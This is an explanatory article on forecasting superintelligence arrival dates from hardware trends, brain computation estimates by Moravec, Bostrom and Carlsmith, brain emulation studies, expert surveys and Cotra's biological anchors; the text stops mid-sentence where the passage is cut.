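# Forecasting when superintelligence could arrive from hardware availability and expert estimates

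## What is being forecast, and how hardware gives a date

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters have tried to date its arrival in two main ways. Some estimate how much computing power such a system needs and then work out when that much will be available. Others ask experts when they expect it to arrive. The methods overlap because the hardware approach also relies on someone's judgment of how much computing power is enough.

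The philosopher Nick Bostrom made one of the clearest early hardware-based forecasts in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote the paper in 1997 and added postscripts until 2008, so it shows both how the method works and where it can mislead.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and transformative AI

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. It could be a single computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not intellects, although they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom's example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

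*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a stricter definition than Bostrom's. It reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can, though its definitions differ too. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines it as doing most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. It also lists a much stricter standard that some forecasters use, under which the AI must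 match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. That standard is only a little below Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so what one forecaster calls AGI can be nearly what another calls superintelligence.

Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects on the world. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might do that while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than AGI or superintelligence so that it would cover such systems. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What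 Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

Even specialists confuse the terms. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, used hardware trends to forecast transformative AI and got a central date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues list her model under transformative AI in the chapter of their review that separates the definitions, but in the next chapter they report her result as a "median AGI arrival around 2050". A reader who sees only that sentence will think Cotra forecast a machine with human-level abilities, but transformative AI could arrive without one.

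The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

### How to measure computing power

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) explains it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it does each second, written FLOP/s. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens FLOP to a stock and FLOP/s to a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10<sup>15</sup>, or a million billion, operations a second) performs 86,400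 petaFLOP in a day, one for each second.

People often confuse the total with the rate, partly because "FLOPs" can stand for either. In the discussion under a forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, someone had apparently misread the total used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3, about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as a speed and compared it with the speed of the brain. One commenter replied that it could not be a speed, since the fastest supercomputer in the world managed only about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would take a little over three years to complete 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

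Older texts, including Bostrom's, write "ops" for operations per second, which corresponds only loosely to FLOP/s. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Estimation* that some older AI models worked mainly with whole-number operations, so it counts those for such models instead of floating-point operations. The difference is small compared with the uncertainties in these forecasts.

An AI system needs computing power ("compute") both for training and for running. Training compute is the total amount developers use to create the model, and running compute is the rate they need to operate it. Suppose a data centre delivers 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. If one copy of the finished model needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the same data centre could then run a thousand copies at once. "Enough hardware for human-level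 AI" could therefore mean enough to train the system or enough to run it, and a forecaster who compares the speed of computers with that of the brain has addressed only the second.

### From a gap to a waiting time

Computing power has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year. Doubling time is another way to express this growth. A quantity that doubles every two years multiplies by about 1.4 each year, and one that doubles every six months multiplies by four.

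Moore's law is the best-known growth pattern of this kind, but its definition is vague. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom stated the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, then conceded in a note that "it is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says". He suggested restating it as growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Genewein and colleagues put that growth at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown faster, about fourfold a year over the last decade, because developers have also raised their spending on hardware about 2.5-fold a year.

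Given a growth rate, the wait follows from one line of algebra. After *T* years the available compute has multiplied by the yearly growth factor *T* times over. Set the result equal to the compute needed, take logarithms, and solve for *T*:

**years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

The logarithms can be in any base. Suppose the system needs a thousand times more compute than anyone has today. In base 10, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. If compute grows fourfold each year, the wait is 3 divided by the logarithm of 4, which is 0.602, or about 5 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, the divisor is 0.146 and the wait is about 20 years.

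| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold increase | Extra wait if the need is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 1.59× | 18 months | 15 years | 5 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 6 months | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3 years | 1 year |

The tenfold rate in the last row is Genewein and colleagues' rough figure for "effective compute", which also includes improvements in software.

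The last column shows why anyone attempts these forecasts. Nobody knows within a factor of ten how much compute a superintelligence needs, but a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only a year or two when growth is fast, compared with seven years when it is slow. The growth rate therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the compute requirement. Forecasters most easily take it for granted because they get it by assuming that a past trend continues.

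This growth may not continue. If compute grows fourfold a year for three years, then only 1.4-fold a year as spending levels off, closing the same thousandfold gap takes about eleven years instead of about five. The first three years yield a 64-fold increase, and the remaining factor of about 16 takes another eight years. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and he expected funding for chip development to level out eventually.

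Bostrom's own calculation fits the formula. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ops, and his lower estimate of the brain's processing rate was 10<sup>14</sup> ops, about 67 times higher. Closing that gap takes about six doublings, or six years if each takes twelve months and nine years if each takes eighteen. He rounded the result to "between 2004 and 2008".

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

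Bostrom reported in his 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> ops, so the hardware arrived on time. He also wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The lack of a breakthrough does not refute the forecast, because 2004 to 2008 was the estimate for when the hardware would be available, which is only one of three questions.

- **When does the hardware exist anywhere?** For Bostrom's lower brain estimate, 2004 to 2008, in the world's best supercomputers.
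- **When can AI developers use enough of it?** Up to a decade later, he thought, depending on funding.
- **When does a system exist that uses it well?** That requires software too. Bostrom proposed to copy the brain's methods of learning, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about them by about 2012.

A working system needs both hardware and software, so on Bostrom's figures human-level AI could hardly have come before 2012. If developers had to wait the full decade for access to the hardware, it would have come as late as 2018. To forecast superintelligence, he added the argument that human-level machines would soon help build better ones.

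The delay before developers get access can be long. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second for several decades while computers became cheaper. Budgets had shrunk just as fast. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and by the 1990s many worked on personal computers. A forecaster who had followed only the world's best hardware would have badly overestimated the computing power available to AI researchers. In the last decade, the same forecaster would have underestimated it, because spending on AI hardware has risen faster than its price has fallen.

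Effects on society come later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes the economy. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads much faster, so the lag for AI may be far shorter. But they point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

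### How to read a forecast with probabilities in it

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland in 2021 put the chance of transformative AI at a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median was therefore 2060, though he did not expect the event in that particular year. The median alone doesn't show the roughly one-in-ten chance he gave to arrival by 2036, or the roughly one-in-three chance he gave to arrival after 2100 or never.

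A forecast may also give no median. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, which is compatible with a median of 2040 or of 2140. Bostrom promised in his abstract to give "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but in 2008 he explained that he put the probability by 2033 below 50%. His median was therefore later than the date people would naturally quote from him.

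The mode, or single most likely year, falls well before the median if the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines slowly. Several news outlets confused the two in early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The year in the title was close to their mode, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years. Reporters found a much longer delay because they compared the old mode with newer medians, or with the output of a model set to a colleague's assumptions. They also confused the milestones. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, wrote of a rolled-back "timeline for AI doom", but the revised forecast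 was for AI that can write software on its own. TechCentral.ie reported the same revision as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2034.

The story was soon out of date. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

A forecast of "in ten years" has to be read with the year it was made, since it means 2008 if made in 1998 and 2036 if made in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, tends to give his estimates as a number of years from the present. Someone who repeats "ten years" every year is postponing the date by a year each time. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in old predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were made, though they caution that the finding comes from a small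 dataset. When a forecaster keeps the same date, the expected wait shrinks instead. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, so his expected wait fell from over four years to about two and a half. A year later his median was the end of 2030, which put the wait at almost five years.

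## How much computing the brain does, and the dates drawn from it

Forecasters mostly based their figure for "compute needed" on the human brain, because for decades it was the only working example of human-level intelligence. Neurons do not do arithmetic, so a forecaster has to decide which of their activities matter for thought, then guess how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect. People have made these choices very differently, and *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. These estimates all cover the compute needed to run a human-level system and leave out the much larger amount needed to train one.

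### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do, at least roughly. The retina, at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain through a cable of about a million fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. That gives:

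**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second**

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing by 100,000 and got 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

The multiplier for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain depends on whether the estimator chooses to scale by neuron count or by volume. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10<sup>12</sup>. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>.

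Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

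The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate motion, signal the absence of something it predicted and adapt to changing light, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. This is Carlsmith's shorter account of *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Artificial neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need very roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s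 for the brain, and scaling up the neural network figure gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith puts little weight on the higher range because those networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

### Counting synapses

Another method counts the brain's signals, regardless of what the tissue is for. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. Bostrom took 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second and carry 5 bits of information each. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, in effect counting each bit as one operation.

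He treated this as close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program that reproduced the behaviour of a whole group might need far less computation than one that simulated every neuron. Moravec's figure works out at only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and that he had in mind efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

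The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied similar quantities. In 1999 he assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second (listed in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2008). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10<sup>16</sup> for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. He gave 10<sup>19</sup> for one that captures the behaviour of every neuron and connection, because he allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal.

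Carlsmith's main method has the same form but much wider ranges. All the estimates below start from about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

| Estimate | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second at each synapse | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (every connection) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
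| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |

Estimates of the brain's computing depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, far less often than most earlier authors assumed. Using that rate instead of 100 times a second lowers Bostrom's estimate to between 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which removes most of the difference between Bostrom's estimate and Moravec's.

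The number of operations per signal is harder to settle. One operation is enough if a spike simply adds to or subtracts from the activity of the next neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which happens to give the same range for the whole brain as the signals do.

### How much biological detail matters

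Sandberg and Bostrom studied whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a copy of it as software. They set out eleven levels of detail, from modules that handle information much as a conventional program does, down to quantum interactions between molecules. The required computing power depends on the level at which finer detail stops mattering. An emulator of an old computer, for instance, reproduces the bits and ignores the electric currents underneath. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is not feasible if the brain has no cut-off either.

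In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants favoured levels 4 to 6, except for two who were more optimistic and two who thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. A level 5 simulation divides the neurons into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments and updates the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second, using 1,000 operations per update. This requires 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Bostrom's count of synaptic signals.

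| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Currents, voltages and ion channels as well | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Chemical concentrations as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
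| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

(The inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list for level 4 actually multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>.)

The years are their estimates of when $1 million would buy the hardware. They found that processing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. The two trends give dates 23 years apart for level 4, but only about 8 of those years come from the difference in growth rates. The trends are already 15 years apart at level 3, giving 2008 and 2023 as the years when $1 million would buy the required 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The supercomputer dates also look too early for a $1 million budget, because they match an extrapolation from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. With $1 million, the paper's own price formula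 gives about 2026 for level 4.

The low and high estimates differ partly because they assume different amounts of knowledge. To run a brain on Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>, programmers have to know what each assembly of neurons does and write efficient code that does the same. A detailed emulation needs much more computing power, but its makers can copy the wiring and the behaviour of the parts without understanding why the whole thing works. Moravec wrote that insisting on a model of every neuron rules out clever shortcuts but spares researchers the search for them. A forecaster who uses a low hardware figure to get an early date is therefore also assuming faster progress in neuroscience or software.

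### Carlsmith's central figure

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do everything the brain does, which is easier to estimate than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it would not show whether a better design could use half as many.

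Carlsmith's other methods are rough checks on the count of signals. One uses a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, using about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. He then supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times more, and that the task uses about 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. These middle values imply 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls the inputs "very made-up".

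Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could perform at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordinary FLOP/s. The limit does not strictly apply to the brain, which need not work through operations of that kind, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

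Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, finds it plausible that matching the brain's abilities takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is required at under 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computing the brain does, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

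### The dates people drew from these figures

Bostrom's earlier date, 2004 to 2008, came from Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Bostrom's own estimate, 10<sup>17</sup>, was about 67,000 times the 1997 supercomputer record, a gap of 16 doublings. Supercomputers would close that gap in late 2013 if their speed doubled every twelve months, or in late 2021 if it doubled every eighteen. Bostrom wrote "about 2015 or 2024", a year or two later than his inputs imply, and did not explain the difference.

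He allowed another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, which moves the date from 2024 to 2034, close to the end of the "first third" of the century in his abstract. In his 2008 postscript, he considered superintelligence by 2033 less likely than not.

Moravec expected a longer wait, since he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when human labor was plentiful and cheap. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In the 1980s he had forecast a tenth of the computing power for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. His new forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar by about the same date, because he now believed that prices were falling faster. Kurzweil was more optimistic and expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second around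 2023.

In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts argued that Moravec had set the price too low. A machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years is worth about $1 million, and at that price the hardware arrives more than a decade sooner. She converted Moravec's estimate to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which cost around $3 an hour to rent. She observed that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened. Hardware for the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour, and would become competitive with a $100-an-hour worker between 2027 and 2055.

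AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a 30% chance that hardware with the brain's power at a human's cost already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. The simplest calculation put the date between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Part of this spread came from hardware prices, which had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run but more recently every 10 to 16 years.

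#### Where 2035 comes from

The year 2035 appears in The Uncertain Future, a web tool that Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. Users entered their own probabilities for questions such as how long Moore's law would last and how much computing power a brain simulation needs, and the tool combined them into a forecast for human-level AI. It offered ready-made estimates for the brain question, including one from the postscript Bostrom added to his paper in 2005.

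That year the Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched Blue Brain, a project to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great biological detail. The column had 10,000 neurons, and simulating it in real time was expected to require a computer running at 22.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. Bostrom reported that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The Uncertain Future's explanation put this at roughly 10,000 times the speed of the best supercomputer of 2008, and said that such machines could exist around 2035 if costs kept falling exponentially. If progress levelled off, they might come much later or never.

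A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so a date of 2035 implies a doubling time of two years. With Bostrom's doubling times of 12 and 18 months, the same gap closes by 2021 or 2028. The requirement is also uncertain. Blue Brain's figure is about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, so a total of 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> covers only 10<sup>10</sup> neurons. With the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons that Bostrom used elsewhere, the total is ten times higher and the date moves to about 2042.

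The tool's probability distribution for the figure was so wide that a requirement a thousand times higher or lower was well within the expected range. At that rate of growth, a thousandfold difference moves the date by twenty years. The 2035 date was also only for hardware that could simulate a brain in detail. Superintelligence would need a working simulation and then something better than a human brain.

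#### Sandberg's simulated futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, handled the uncertainty by generating 100,000 possible futures at random. Each had its own level of detail for the emulation, usually near electrophysiology, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for computer prices that fitted past data but eventually levelled off. Serious work on brain scanning began within the next thirty years and took about a decade, while the neuroscience needed to interpret the scans took a much less predictable time. Emulation arrived when hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

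The median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures exclude the fifth of futures in which computers never became powerful enough. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases and neuroscience in 35%. When neuroscience came last, computers were often far more powerful than one emulation needed, so the first successful emulation could immediately run in many copies or much faster than a person thinks.

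The result depends heavily on how one extends the price curve, which can shift the median date by half a century. With an older set of price data, the median moved to 2059, but half of the futures never produced an emulation. With a plain exponential, it moved to 2115, because long-run average growth is slower than growth since 2000. Sandberg acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own guesses, but it is useful for seeing which of them matter.

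### The dates against the machines

| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Estimate it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec, 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith's central figure, 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Bostrom, 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, 10<sup>18</sup> |

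Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. He expected computers to reach 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second between 2015 and 2024, and Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed that speed within the window. From the 1997 record to Summit, supercomputer speed doubled about every fifteen months, midway between the two rates he had considered. He also reported in 2000 that IBM expected a machine with more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second around 2005, but no machine reached that speed until 2008.

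Single chips now match some estimates of the brain's computing power too. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, an Nvidia processor that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. Its successor, the H100, released in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate. By the same measure, 20,000 H100s reach the 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s that The Uncertain Future expected around 2035, and AI companies had clusters of that size by 2024, about a decade early. A brain simulation might still run poorly on them, since it would need a great deal of memory and constant communication between chips.

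The price forecasts were less accurate. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $1,000 buys less than 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Kurzweil's forecast of 10<sup>16</sup> for 2023 was at least a hundred times too high. Moravec's lower target was still about a factor of ten away in 2020 at the V100's price, with most of his forecast decade remaining. But price mattered less than he expected, because companies were willing to spend far more than twenty million dollars on a computer for AI.

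The forecasts failed most clearly on software. Bostrom had guessed that neuroscience might supply it by about 2012, but in 2020 Carlsmith found that researchers still could not reliably measure how a single neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Engineers instead developed capable software using backpropagation, a method Bostrom had doubted. Backpropagation trains an artificial neural network by tracing an error back through the network and adjusting each connection to reduce it. Bostrom thought it worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. In 2012, a much larger network trained by backpropagation won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers have used the same method to train the large AI models since.

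Moravec predicted this more accurately. He expected large computers to learn from huge sets of examples "at the factory" and the results to be copied into many smaller machines. Developers now train and distribute AI models in roughly this way.

If his estimate or Carlsmith's is about right, the best supercomputers could have run a brain's worth of computation by 2005 or 2008, long before anyone had software to match. Grace pointed out in 2015 that if the world passes human-level hardware and nothing much happens, hardware cannot be overwhelmingly important on its own. Defenders of the high estimates can reply that the world has not passed that level yet, since at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s a brain would still need ten million H100s.

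## How much computing it takes to train such a system

A computer that can run a mind may not be nearly powerful enough to train one, because training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a huge number of examples.

The simplest estimate treats growing up as the training. It takes Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and multiplies it by about 32 years:

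**10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**

One H100 chip is fast enough to run such a brain but would need 32 years to train it. About 130 of them at full speed would finish in three months. That is little computing by current standards, but the estimate may be far too low. Machines may learn less efficiently than children do, and evolution may have already shaped much of a newborn's brain. Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around these uncertainties in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*.

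### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 methods, then estimated when an AI project could afford it. A transformative model is a single model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. The figures below mostly follow the summary of her report in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

Her lifetime anchor uses the same idea as the calculation above, but her median for it is about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times higher. She went higher partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing the video game StarCraft II, used enough compute to have a substantial chance of being transformative, which it clearly was not.

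The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared, treating evolution as one long search for the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, or a few thousand FLOP/s per animal.

The choice between these two anchors depends on how much of the brain's ability comes from learning after birth. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) disagreed about this. One compared a newborn's brain to a neural network that has already had most of its training. Another replied that the genome holds far less information than the synapses store, so evolution could have supplied little more than a good way of learning.

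Most of the weight in Cotra's model goes to three neural network anchors, which take only the brain's processing rate from biology. They assume a model that computes about as fast as the brain and has as many parameters as neural networks of that speed usually have. Then:

**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. The horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a model that learns to plan research projects, it could be months.

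The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, and one of Cotra's readers gives her median for it as 22 trillion. Her medium range of horizons is centered on about 32,000 subjective seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying these gives 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> subjective seconds, or about 22 billion years of experience. If the model uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, training takes 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions and got a median of about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP for this anchor, which would take an H100 about a trillion years.

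Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. It could be anywhere from one subjective second to a billion, and training compute rises in proportion to it.

The genome anchor also uses the brain's processing rate, but it sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. A model this small needs fewer data points, but each one takes years of experience, because evolution tests a genome over an animal's life. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, partly because current neural networks do not look much like genomes.

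| Anchor | What it treats as training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Search for a genome-sized set of parameters | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
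| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low, so the probability in her model never exceeds 90%, however late the date.

### From a requirement to a yearly probability

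Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020. From there, three trends make a given training run affordable:

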